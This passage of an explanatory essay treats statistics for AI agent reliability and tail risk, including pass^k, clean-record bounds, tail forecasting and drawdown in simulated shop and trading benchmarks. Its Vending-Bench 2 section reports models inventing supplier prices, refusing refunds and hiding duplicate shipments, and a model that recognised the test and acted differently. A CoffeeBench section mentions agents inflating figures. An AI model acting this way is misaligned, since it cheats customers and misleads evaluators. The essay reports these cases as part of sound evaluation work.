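Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on each attempt at every task. Its pass@5 is 99.999%, but its pass^5 is $0.9^5$, or 59%. Another agent always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest, so its pass@5 and pass^5 are both 90%. The two agents have the same average score, but the operator of the second can learn which tasks it fails and give those to someone else.

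On a pass/fail scale, the worst of $k$ runs scores 1 only if all of them succeed, so pass^k is the average worst-episode score in groups of $k$ runs. It is stricter than the mean about how often an agent fails, but like any pass/fail score, it doesn't measure how severe the failures are.

Evaluators can estimate pass^k from $n$ runs with $c$ successes by working out what share of all possible groups of $k$ runs contain only successes:

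$$\widehat{\text{pass\^{}}k} = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With nine successes in ten runs, this gives a pass^5 of 50%. Raising the observed success rate to the fifth power gives 59%, but this shortcut overstates pass^k on average.

### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, went further, with twelve metrics in four groups:

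- **Consistency:** whether repeated runs of a task agree in their outcome, their mix of actions, the order of those actions and their cost.
- **Robustness:** how much accuracy an agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the request.
- **Predictability:** whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- **Safety:** how often the agent breaks a rule, and how severe the violations are.

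The Princeton University team tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. The team used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because the rest contained errors. Each model attempted each task five times. The researchers turned off random sampling where they could, so agents with ordinary settings may be less consistent than these results suggest.

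Their score for consistent outcomes is the average of $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$ over all tasks, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of successful runs. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the split is three to two. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the score is useful only alongside the success rate.

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Agents usually chose similar kinds of actions from run to run but varied their order, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rewording a request caused more trouble than tool failures. Princeton University's *Key Findings* reports a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for every model.

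### A safety score that is itself an average

For safety, Rabanser and colleagues multiply the chance of a rule violation by the average severity of violations and subtract the result from 1:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{safety}} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \mathbb{E}[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}]$$

A language model rates each run's worst violation as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1). Since a run without violations has a severity of zero, the product is the mean severity over all runs.

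Suppose one agent commits a low-severity violation (0.25) in 4% of runs and another commits a high-severity violation (1) in 1%. Both score 0.99, but the average severity in the worst 1% of runs distinguishes them, at 0.25 for the first agent and 1 for the second. Severity is capped at 1, so the worst possible disaster counts only four times as much as a low-severity violation.

The researchers leave this safety score out of their overall reliability score because they regard violations as a tail phenomenon that averaging with other qualities would hide. They treat safety as a hard constraint that any decline breaches. This prevents good consistency from offsetting bad safety, but frequent minor violations can still offset rare severe ones within the safety score. Their breakdown of violations by severity is more informative. On τ-bench, recent models broke far fewer rules than older ones,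 and high-severity violations were rare. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, use the same product of frequency and severity. They add that severity is often heavy-tailed in agents, meaning that most failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. The estimated average then depends largely on whether a catastrophic failure happened to occur during the test.

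### How success falls with the number of steps

Many benchmark tasks take a few steps, while a deployed agent may take hundreds. If each step succeeds independently with probability $r$, a task of $H$ steps succeeds with probability $r^H$. At $r = 0.99$, the success rate is 92% for 8 steps and 37% for 100.

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested this formula in 10,664 runs of nine models on four artificial tasks. The formula fitted better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the task closest to real agent work, the model had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time. Seven of the nine models always succeeded when the chain had two steps, but none succeeded in more than a third of attempts when it had 16 steps. These models, which include GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, are several generations old, so the exact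 rates are weak evidence about current agents.

The number of steps seemed to matter more than the length of the text the model had to read. When Mittal shortened the text but kept the same number of operations, success fell faster as tasks grew longer. Shortening an agent's history to save money could therefore make long runs less reliable.

A single per-step rate is still a poor basis for prediction, because accuracy per step in long runs fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. Mittal gives an average rate of 0.61 and projects a success rate of 42% over eight steps, but $0.61^8$ is only 2%. Both figures could be right if Mittal projected success separately for each combination of model and task and then averaged the results, because a few nearly perfect combinations would keep the average high.

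The per-step rate also does not measure how severe the errors are. Two agents may each get 99% of steps right, while one makes only typing errors and the other sometimes deletes files. A disaster can also happen in a run that completes its task. Operators therefore need a separate estimate of how often disasters occur.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose an agent has a probability $p$ of causing a disaster in each run, and runs are independent. The chance of $n$ runs without a disaster is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which a record that clean would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

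$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works well once $n$ is above about 20.

| Runs without a disaster | 95% upper limit on the true rate | Chance of seeing at least one disaster if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 14% | 33% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 87% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 99.8% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | over 99.9% |

The Princeton study and some simulated-business benchmarks use five runs. Even if all five are clean, the agent could still have a disaster in almost half of its runs. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 clean runs. If each run lasts a month, that is about 25 years of agent time, although many runs can happen in parallel.

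*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the general form of this calculation, the Clopper-Pearson interval, to harmful replies. After a test with no failures, the interval runs from zero to an upper limit, and the test can't show where in that range the true rate lies. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) write in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* that "zero is not a rate", and cite an evaluation of OpenAI's o4-mini that found no misgrading in 2,800 runs. That result is compatible with a rate of 0.11%, or about 1,100 cases in a million runs.

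The limit depends on the confidence level, so readers need to know that level to compare limits. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) gives an upper limit of 0.00053% on the failure rate of models with no failures in a million answers to school mathematics problems. The table's method would give 0.0003%. The higher figure matches a two-sided 99% interval.

Evaluators also need to choose the number of runs beforehand. Showing a disaster rate below 1% takes 299 runs if no disasters occur and 473 if one does. Suppose an evaluator plans 299 runs and extends the test to 473 only if exactly one disaster occurs. An agent with a true rate of 1% would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, because it could still pass after one disaster.

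An upper limit per run applies only to runs of the same length. For example, the 299 clean runs might have had 20 steps each, or 5,980 steps in total. If the risk per step is constant, its upper limit is about 0.05%, and a run of 1,000 steps could have a 39% chance of disaster. If the risk rises during a run, as the error rate did in Mittal's tests, the chance of disaster could be higher.

### When runs share a cause

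These limits assume independent runs. The Princeton team made 130 runs per model on τ-bench, five on each of 26 tasks. An independent set of 130 clean runs would give an upper limit of 2.3%, but a hazard absent from those 26 tasks could not appear in any of the team's runs. Repeating a task measures how much the agent's behavior varies on it, and more tasks are needed to cover more situations.

Failures can also cluster in time. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 cases of self-driving cars from four companies leaving autonomous mode during road tests in California. Waymo's monthly counts had about twice the variance expected if the events were independent. The company's rate per mile appeared to fall by 2.1% a month, with a standard error of 1.1 points. Allowing for the extra variance raised the standard error to 1.6 points, and the researchers could no longer distinguish the trend from zero.

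Shared causes matter most when a disaster requires several successes in a row. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that must pass several milestones before it can do something dangerous, such as acquiring resources. Suppose a hidden condition in 1% of deployments lets the agent pass every milestone, and without it the agent passes none. Tests of each milestone would find an average pass rate of 1%. For two milestones, multiplying the rates gives a risk of 0.01%, but the true risk is 1%.

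Even without shared causes, how much a clean record shows depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. In their example, an agent fails all ten test attempts at each of four milestones, and the evaluator wants 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the task is at most 1%. The record supports that confidence for 169 deployment attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to pass a milestone in deployment than in the test, which the evaluator can't check from the test itself.

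### Too few runs in the tail

Estimating CVaR takes even more runs than estimating a failure rate, because CVaR also measures how bad the failures are. With five runs, the worst 5% is a quarter of one run, so the estimated CVaR is just the worst result.

A hundred runs can still be too few to estimate the tail. Suppose an agent gains 10 in 99% of runs and loses 1,000 in the other 1%. Its true CVaR for the worst 5% of runs is −192. About 37% of 100-run tests contain no large loss and give an estimate of +10. Another 37% contain exactly one and give the correct value. The rest contain two or more and give −394 or worse.

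The bootstrap is a common way to put an interval around such an estimate. It repeatedly draws new samples from the recorded runs and recalculates the estimate each time. Chan and colleagues use it for their rankings. But if the recorded runs contain no disaster, the new samples won't either. In the example, the interval would run from +10 to +10, as if the estimate were certain. A report on a test with no disasters should therefore include the upper limit on the disaster rate beside the CVaR.

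The worst observed run has a different problem, in that it tends to get worse as the test gets longer. If $F(x)$ is the chance that one run loses no more than $x$, the chance that the worst of $n$ runs loses more than $x$ is

$$P(\text{worst loss} > x) = 1 - F(x)^n$$

An agent with 500 test runs will usually have a larger worst loss than an identical agent with five. If losses follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10, for example, the expected worst loss is 23 in 5 runs, 45 in 50 and 68 in 500. To compare two such agents, evaluators can draw many random groups of five runs from the larger set and average the groups' worst losses.

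*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses the formula to predict the riskiest of many new queries to a language model. Measurements on 30% of a set of 7,725 queries gave reliable predictions for the other 70%. However, the set consisted of 309 original queries with 25 paraphrases each. Unless the split kept all paraphrases of the same query together, most of the "new" queries had paraphrases among the measured 30%.

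### Forecasting beyond the worst observed result

An estimate based only on recorded losses gives zero probability to any loss larger than the worst one recorded. Extreme value theory estimates the probability of larger losses by assuming that the far tail continues the pattern of the nearer tail.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, apply this idea to harmful replies. For each test query, they estimate the probability $p$ that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour. Even if every sampled reply is harmless, these probabilities show how close the model came. The method then has three steps:

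1. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, $\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$, where $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$.
3. Extend the line to the score that only one query in $n$ exceeds, where $n$ is the number of queries expected in deployment.

Suppose that among 1,000 test queries, the riskiest has a probability of $10^{-4}$ and the tenth riskiest $10^{-6}$. If the line passes through these two points, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the riskiest query's exponent by a third. The riskiest of 10,000 queries would then have a probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7%.

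In tests of requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time. The researchers also forecast how likely a model was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, with an average error of 5 percentage points.

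Those experiments concern single replies. For a long-running agent, an evaluator would need a comparable measure of near-failure, such as the probability that the agent chooses a destructive command at a given moment.

When the outcome is a financial loss, evaluators can instead fit the generalised Pareto distribution, as Davar and colleagues did in training. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that the distribution's tail average (CVaR) is finite only if the shape parameter $\xi$ is below 1. Otherwise, the estimate tends to keep growing as runs accumulate. A low threshold for the tail gives more data but may include losses that don't follow the tail's pattern.

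### When the forecast fails

Small samples can produce convincing but false tail estimates. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, measured how toxic a language model's replies were, with and without noise in its input. With 2,000 prompts, the estimated tail shape $\xi$ appeared to rise from 0.69 to 0.97, and the fit passed a standard test. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was only 0.009. Zhou calculates that reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 takes at least 1,570 results beyond the threshold for each model. If the threshold marks the worst 5%, each model needs about 31,400 runs, which few operators of long-running agents could complete.

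The scoring scale can also distort estimates of the tail. The toxicity scores could not exceed 1, and many of the worst replies clustered just below that limit. On this scale the four tested models seemed to have very heavy tails, with $\xi$ between 0.9 and 1.2. After Zhou converted the scores to a scale without limits, $\xi$ was close to zero or slightly negative. An agent evaluator would face the same problem with severity ratings that stop at "high".

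More data of the same kind won't help if deployment contains a rare situation that the test lacks. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) give the example of a prompt type that occurs once in 100 million prompts. A test of a million prompts would probably miss it, while a deployment of ten billion would include it about a hundred times.

They tested the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues on real user prompts marked as toxic. For all eleven models, the method underestimated the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, in one example by a factor of about 60. They propose fine-tuning the model until its worst results follow the line, which cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in a password game and a simple maze with traps. Fine-tuning helps in situations that resemble the training data, but the forecast would still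 miss a leak through a tool that nobody included in the test.

### Making rare failures common

Evaluators with access to the model itself can use the idea behind importance sampling by making a known failure more frequent and correcting for the increase. Reichherzer and colleagues do this with a model fine-tuned to write secure code. They reverse the fine-tuning and push the model's word probabilities beyond their original values until insecure code appears often enough to count. They use these failures to estimate how fast the failure rate changes, then extrapolate back to the rate for the fine-tuned model.

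The method can estimate rates of about one in 100,000 from up to about 1,000 checked outputs, while measuring them directly might take hundreds of thousands of runs. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) alters a model's weights for the same purpose and tests its method on events as rare as one in a billion.

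Both methods measure the randomness in a model's own output, not how often a supplier will send a misleading invoice or a backup will be corrupt. The evaluator must also know in advance which failure to look for, and needs more access to the model than an operator who rents it over the internet usually has.

### What a report should state

Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, documented evidence and a measure of exposure, such as hours of work or number of tool calls. In their study of self-driving cars, raw incident counts would have ranked the four companies differently from incidents per mile. If the model, its instructions or its tools change, the operator has to repeat the affected tests.

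For an agent's tail risk, the report should at least give the number and length of the runs, the tail level, an interval and a description of the worst run. A report on a purchasing agent might read as follows:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Runs | 300 planned and completed, on 300 different order histories |
| Run length | 30 simulated days, or up to 1,000 actions |
| Failure | Any unauthorised payment, or any loss above 500 |
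| Failures observed | 2 (0.7%), with a 95% interval of 0.1% to 2.4% |
| Data losses | None, with a 95% upper limit of 1.0% per run |
| CVaR of returns | −140 in the worst 5%, an average of 15 runs |
| Worst run | A loss of 900 after the agent paid one invoice twice |

If the report includes drawdown, it also needs to say how often the evaluator read the account.

The description of the worst run should explain what the agent did, when someone could first have noticed the problem, and how much of the loss was recoverable. It can reveal a danger that the recorded loss understates. The purchasing agent lost 900 because the invoice was for 900. If it pays twice whenever a confirmation message arrives late, the same fault could cost 90,000 on a larger order.

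## Drawdown in simulated businesses and trading accounts

A simulated business compresses months of an agent's decisions into hours or days of computing, so evaluators can complete several full-length runs. Each run also has a balance that they can check for every simulated day. Most of these tests still rank agents by their average final result. E-Commerce Bench, the online-shop test mentioned earlier, also reports a drawdown for every model, so readers can see how much the ranking depends on the measure.

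### A year of online selling

Fan and colleagues, several of whom are on Alibaba's Qwen team, gave each of 18 language models 100,000 yuan to run shops for a year on a simulated Chinese online marketplace. Four of the 18 are Qwen models. Each model can run up to four shops at once. It chooses what to sell, bargains with suppliers by message, sets prices, ships orders and handles returns. Of the 576 suppliers, 152 are fraudulent. Some overcharge, and others send defective goods or deliver less than the model paid for.

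Much of the danger comes from the timing of payments. The agent pays for goods as soon as it agrees a price, but the revenue from a sale stays in escrow for nine days after shipping and then in a platform wallet until the agent withdraws it. In one example, an order for 40 units cost 2,447 yuan and brought in its first cash on day 16. An agent can therefore sell at a profit and still go bankrupt, because only the bank account counts towards the limit of ten overdrawn mornings in a row.

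Each model went through the same simulated year five times. Fixed rules determine how much customers buy and which prices suppliers accept, and the few random numbers are the same in every run. The suppliers' wording and advertised delivery times can differ, but a large gap between two of a model's runs comes mostly from the model's decisions.

### How drawdown changes the ranking

The table shows seven of the 18 models. Assets and drawdown are averages over five episodes, and the second-to-last column shows what their spread implies about the worst episode.

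| Model | Year-end assets (thousand yuan) | Rank by assets | Mean drawdown | Rank by drawdown | Largest drawdown in five episodes | Bankruptcies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,431 | 1 | 27.8% | 9 | 32–43% | 0 |
| Fable 5 | 805 | 2 | 14.1% | 3 | 16–23% | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 702 | 3 | 59.1% | 16 | about 111% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 498 | 4 | 13.0% | 2 | 15–23% | 0 |
| GLM 5.2 (high) | 301 | 6 | 12.7% | 1 | 15–21% | 0 |
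| Claude Opus 4.6 | 258 | 9 | 58.7% | 15 | 74–119% | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview | 190 | 11 | 16.6% | 4 | 21–32% | 0 |

GPT-5.5 drops from third place to sixteenth, while DeepSeek's model climbs from eleventh to fourth. Across all 18 models, the rank correlation between high assets and low drawdown is 0.54, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation.

An operator who cares about both earnings and drawdown can rule out most of the models. On average, Fable 5 earned more than GPT-5.5 with a quarter of the drawdown. Every model except GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM 5.2 (high) is beaten on both measures by another model. The drawdowns of the last three differ by less than 1.5 percentage points, which is within the noise of five episodes. In practice the choice is between GPT-5.6 Sol, with 1.4 million yuan and a typical drawdown of 28%, and Fable 5, with 0.8 million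 yuan and a typical drawdown of 14%.

These percentages are lower than the usual formula would give for a business that grows. Fan and colleagues divide the largest fall in yuan, rather than in percent, by the highest assets of the whole episode, even if the business reached them after the fall. Suppose assets go from 100 to 40, then to 1,000, 900 and finally 1,400. The largest fall in yuan is from 1,000 to 900, so the score is 100/1,400, or 7%. The usual formula would give 60%, for the early fall from 100 to 40. The benchmark's method thus favours models whose businesses grow a lot, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which ended with 14 times its stake.

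Total assets leave out stock, so part of each fall may also be ordinary spending on stock. Only the stock records would show how much of that spending the agent later recovered through sales.

Measured drawdown also depends on the source of the daily readings. Fan and colleagues took the falls from the simulator's daily history but the peaks from a written record that doesn't always match it. When they recalculated the falls from the written record, the average drawdown of Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 45.0% to 50.2%, although the order of the models hardly changed.

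### The missing worst episode

The benchmark ranks solvency by the mean of five drawdowns. It gives a standard deviation with each mean but doesn't tabulate the worst episode, although that is the figure an operator with a single shop may need most. The mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ of $n$ values still limit how large the biggest of them can be:

$$m + \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} \;\le\; \text{largest value} \;\le\; m + \frac{(n-1)\,s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

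The worst drawdown is at the lower limit if four of the five episodes tie for the worst and the other is much better, and at the upper limit if one episode is bad and the other four are equally good. GPT-5.6 Sol had a mean drawdown of 27.8% and a standard deviation of 8.4 points, so its worst drawdown was between 32% and 43%. An operator who refuses any drawdown above 25% can therefore accept Fable 5 on this evidence but must reject GPT-5.6 Sol. Five episodes are weak evidence about the next fifty, as the limits for clean records showed.

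GPT-5.5 went bankrupt on day 17 in two of its five episodes, having sold nothing and owing about 10,500 yuan. Its peak in each was the opening 100,000 yuan, so it lost about 110,500 yuan, or 111% of the peak. Drawdown averaged 59.1% across all five episodes, so the other three must have averaged about 25%. By the same arithmetic, those three ended with an average of about 1.18 million yuan.

GPT-5.5 either lost everything within three weeks or did nearly as well as the top model, with a similar drawdown, so its averages didn't resemble any single run. The drawdowns in its three successful years alone would not have revealed the risk of bankruptcy to an evaluator. Both outcomes occurred in the same simulated world, so bad market luck can't explain the difference.

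Counting the cost of failures in the mean, as the argument for averages recommends, could also lower GPT-5.5's rank. Its mean of 702,000 yuan already includes the money lost in the two bankruptcies. If each bankruptcy cost the operator a further $L$, the mean would fall by $0.4L$, and GPT-5.5 would drop below Claude Opus 4.8 once $L$ exceeded about 510,000 yuan, roughly five times the stake. GPT-5.5 might stay in third place for an operator who can start another shop the next day, but not for one who would lose a home or a trading licence.

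### Bankruptcy and cash reserves

Ten of the 90 episodes ended in bankruptcy. Qwen3.5-Plus had four of them, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had two each. All four models lost more than half of their peak assets on average, partly because the bankruptcies themselves raise the mean. A bankrupt business has usually lost nearly everything, so two bankruptcies in five episodes contribute about 40 percentage points to the mean drawdown. The association between bankruptcy and high average drawdown therefore doesn't show that a moderate drawdown predicts a later collapse.

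Drawdown shows some large losses that the bankruptcy count misses. Qwen3.6-Plus never went bankrupt, but its average drawdown was 58%, and it finished with less than half its stake. Qwen3.7-Max ended one year with 6,290 yuan, a 94% loss that didn't count as a bankruptcy.

An operator would also have had more time to intervene in some collapses than in others. GPT-5.5's bank account was overdrawn on day 8, and no model in any episode had money in its wallet before day 15. In one Qwen3.5-Plus episode, the agent opened four shops on 1 January and put three fifths of its stake into stock. It sold only 1,428 units in 130 days, and half of its 24 purchase orders went to fraudulent suppliers, but its bank balance did not close below zero until 2 May. The agent closed three of the shops one day before the bankruptcy deadline, which raised too little to save the business.

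A drawdown alarm would have sounded in January, when the agent bought the stock. But it would also have sounded in many healthy runs, because 49 of the 90 episodes had their lowest bank balance that month. Slow sales over the following weeks would have been a better sign that this purchase was a mistake.

Drawdown of total assets also doesn't show a shortage of ready cash. Moving money from the wallet to the bank can prevent bankruptcy, but it leaves total assets unchanged. The 90 episodes included 177 overdrawn mornings, and on 66 of them the agent could have covered the gap with money already in the wallet. One Claude Opus 4.6 episode survived 15 overdrawn mornings because they did not come ten in a row. An operator of such a shop would want an automatic transfer and a separate limit on the bank balance, whatever the drawdown.

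Models that kept large reserves survived but grew more slowly. Three models kept more than 15,000 yuan in the bank throughout every episode, and they finished sixth, tenth and eleventh by assets. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, the two biggest earners, held the smallest average reserves of the 14 models that never went bankrupt. GPT-5.6 Sol's account was overdrawn on seven mornings across its five years. Fable 5's was never overdrawn, but its lowest balance averaged about 1,300 yuan.

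This comparison can't show how much profit a reserve sacrifices, because the models also differ in how well they bargain, choose products and set prices. For example, GLM 5.2 earned 301,000 yuan and had the lowest drawdown of all with its reasoning effort at "high", but at "max" it earned 115,000 yuan and had a drawdown of 36%. A direct test would run one model under several required reserves and compare its profits and bankruptcies.

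Fan and colleagues report drawdown, the number of mornings the account was overdrawn and the lowest bank balance, but not recovery time. Two businesses with a 30% drawdown would get the same drawdown score even if one regained its peak in a week and the other took months.

### Vending-Bench and its successor

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) introduced the vending-machine test that later shop simulations built on. The agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day for the machine's location, orders goods by email and sets the prices. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. The score was net worth, with unsold stock valued at its wholesale price, so buying goods didn't count as a loss.

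That first version listed the lowest result beside the mean. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest mean, $2,217.93, but its worst run ended with $476. Gemini 1.5 Flash had the same worst result and a mean of $571.85. o3-mini averaged $906.86, less than half of Sonnet's mean, but made a profit in four of five runs, compared with Sonnet's three. A person who tried the task once finished with $844.05, more than any model had at the end of its worst run. Backlund and Petersson point out that the person, with one attempt, had fewer chances of a bad result than the models, which had five.

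The lowest balance is a poor measure of what went wrong in the worst runs. In one that lasted about 18 simulated days, Sonnet mistook orders in transit for delivered goods and failed to stock the machine. It also misread the rules and concluded that ten days without sales meant the business had failed. It then sent out notices closing the business, and tried to contact the FBI when the daily fee was still charged. The fees for 18 days come to $36, but an agent that behaved this way with a larger budget or real customers could do far more harm.

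Backlund and Petersson also reported how long each agent kept selling, which can't be worked out from the final total alone. Sonnet's sales stopped after 102 days on average, 82% of the way through its runs, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's stopped after 35 days, 44% of the way through. During its longest run, o3-mini sometimes waited for the next day without restocking the machine or writing to suppliers. The date when sales stopped would be more useful to an operator than the maximum drawdown, because a loss of $2 a day adds up to only a small drawdown over the first few weeks.

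In *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs lengthened its test to a full year and added dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and demands for refunds. It now scores agents only by the money in their bank account at the end, and the headline score is the mean of five runs. A run ends early if the agent fails to pay the daily fee for more than ten consecutive days.

The leaderboard gives a "±" figure with each mean but doesn't define it beside the results, and the possible range of the worst run depends on what it means. Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 ± $2,094, and GPT-5.6 Terra averaged $7,343 ± $373. If these figures are standard deviations, Opus 5's worst year ended with at least $7,436, which is more than Terra's worst. If they are standard errors of the mean, the standard deviations are $\sqrt{5}$ times larger. Opus 5's worst year could then have ended with between about $2,800 and $9,100, and Terra's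 with between about $5,900 and $7,000, so either model could have had the lower worst year.

Readers can also switch the leaderboard to the geometric mean, the $n$th root of the product of the $n$ results, which gives low results more weight. Four runs that end with $15,000 and one that ends with $500 have an ordinary mean of $12,100 but a geometric mean of about $7,600. The geometric mean is the closest thing to a tail measure on the leaderboard, although it becomes zero if any run ends with nothing.

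The leaderboard's chart of money over time averages the five runs, which can hide drops in individual runs. Suppose one run goes from 100 to 50 and back to 100, while another stays at 100 and then drops to 50. Their average falls from 100 to 75 and stays there, a drawdown of 25%, although each run had a drawdown of 50%. Leaving bankrupt runs out of the average also distorts the curve. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5.5's average curve in their test rises once its bankrupt episodes leave the sample.

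### The current leaderboard and its blind spots

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Vending-Bench 2 with a mean of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) put GPT-6 Sol second with $14,428, ahead of Grok 4.7 with $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 with $9,235. Andon Labs ran each of these three newcomers six times. It estimates, in a figure cited by Epoch AI, that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, far more than any of these models made.

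Some of this money came at other people's expense. Claude Opus 5.5 invented lower prices from earlier suppliers to get discounts and refused refunds to customers. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not been charged for, and Grok 4.7 concealed duplicate shipments and refused most refunds. Each refused refund prevents a drop in the balance and leaves the final balance higher. An agent that cheats its customers can therefore have a higher mean and a smaller drawdown than an honest one. Neither measure includes the customers' losses unless the evaluator deducts those losses from the agent's account.

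By mid-November Claude Fable 5.2 had joined the leaderboard in twelfth place, according to 新智元's Chinese-language article *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Andon Labs found that the model identified the scenario as a test and recalled details from the benchmark's paper. It treated a supplier's closure as a trap and a customer's complaint as an exam question. It also bargained weakly and placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts.

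If the model placed small orders because it suspected a test, it might be less cautious in a real shop. Small orders tend to produce small drawdowns because less money is tied up at any time. A low drawdown is therefore weak evidence of prudence when the model recognises that it is in a simulation.

### Survival in other business simulations

Several other business tests report an average score together with a measure of survival. Survival is simpler than drawdown and doesn't depend on how the evaluator values stock. *CEO Arena* (2026) has agents run competing companies for 500 simulated days. It ranks eight language models and a rule-based player by mean score, reports each one's bankruptcy rate and plots every company's cash balance. Each player has 24 results, nearly five times as many as in the shop tests.

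Those 24 results come from three random seeds and eight line-ups of rivals. In seven of the eight line-ups, the rule-based player replaces one of a model's competitors. Changing the rivals shows whether a company survives only because a particular rival is weak, which five runs in one fixed world can't show. The results are still not independent, because companies in the same market share its shocks and eight of each player's results share a seed.

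*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) puts agents in charge of the finances of a simulated lender with $15 million in cash and 5,000 borrowers. The simulation, EnterpriseArena, lasts up to 132 months and includes recessions and expansions. Its results for 11 models are averages over five rounds. *Procedural Graphs* (2026) uses the same simulation to test a way of guiding agents. It reports the share of runs that last all 132 months and the shares that reach months 32, 59 and 112, which are checkpoints related to three simulated economic crises.

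The checkpoints show roughly when runs fail, which the final survival rate does not. Suppose two agents each survive to the end in 40% of their runs. If most of one agent's runs fail before month 32 and most of the other's fail after month 112, an operator who reviews the business every five years could use the second agent but not the first. In *Procedural Graphs*, a run that ends in bankruptcy can still have a positive score because the score averages performance over time. An agent could earn well for nine years, fail in the tenth, and score higher than a cautious agent that survived.

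Survival is still a coarse measure, because a lender that finishes with one dollar counts the same as one that was never in difficulty. Drawdown can separate the two, but the evaluator has to trust the accounts used to calculate it. In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), six agents run the farms, roasters and shops of a coffee supply chain for 90 simulated days, and each tries to maximise its net income. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most, closely followed by GPT-6 Astra. *CoffeeBench* also tested whether agents under pressure to meet performance targets inflate their figures. An agent that keeps its own books and inflates them during a bad month would hide the fall that drawdown is supposed to measure.

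### Why drawdown is standard in trading tests

Trading benchmarks avoid most of these accounting problems. If an agent holds widely traded shares, anyone can calculate the account's daily value by multiplying the number of shares by the closing price and adding the cash. A fall in the share price lowers the account's value immediately, so the agent can't delay recording the loss. Evaluators can then calculate maximum drawdown in one line of code and compare it across agents that hold entirely different shares. LiveTradeBench, the live-price test by Yu and colleagues, reports maximum drawdown this way.

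Drawdown calculations are less reliable for assets that seldom trade, such as some options. Suppose an agent buys a contract for 55, after which sellers ask 55 and the best buyer offers 45. The drawdown is 9% if the contract is valued at the midpoint of 50, but 18% if it is valued at the 45 the agent could sell it for. Benchmark designers who include such assets need to state which price they use, because the choice can change the ranking of agents that trade at different speeds.

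An accurate drawdown still doesn't measure skill, because it depends heavily on how much of the account was in the market. The following example compares three accounts run without any decisions. One holds the whole market, one keeps half its money in the market and half in cash, and one holds only cash. Each period has two steps, and the second account returns to an even split after the first step.

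| Account | Return when the market falls 20%, then rises 40% | Maximum drawdown | Return when the market rises 20%, then falls 20% | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in the market | +12% | 20% | −4% | 20% |
| Half in cash | +8% | 10% | −1% | 10% |
| All in cash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the first period, return and drawdown rank the accounts in opposite orders. In the second, the two measures agree, and cash ranks first on both. The accounts followed the same rules in both periods, so the market caused the conflict between the measures. A trading benchmark can therefore make cautious models look unprofitable in a rising market and wise a few months later.

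### Separating the agent from the market

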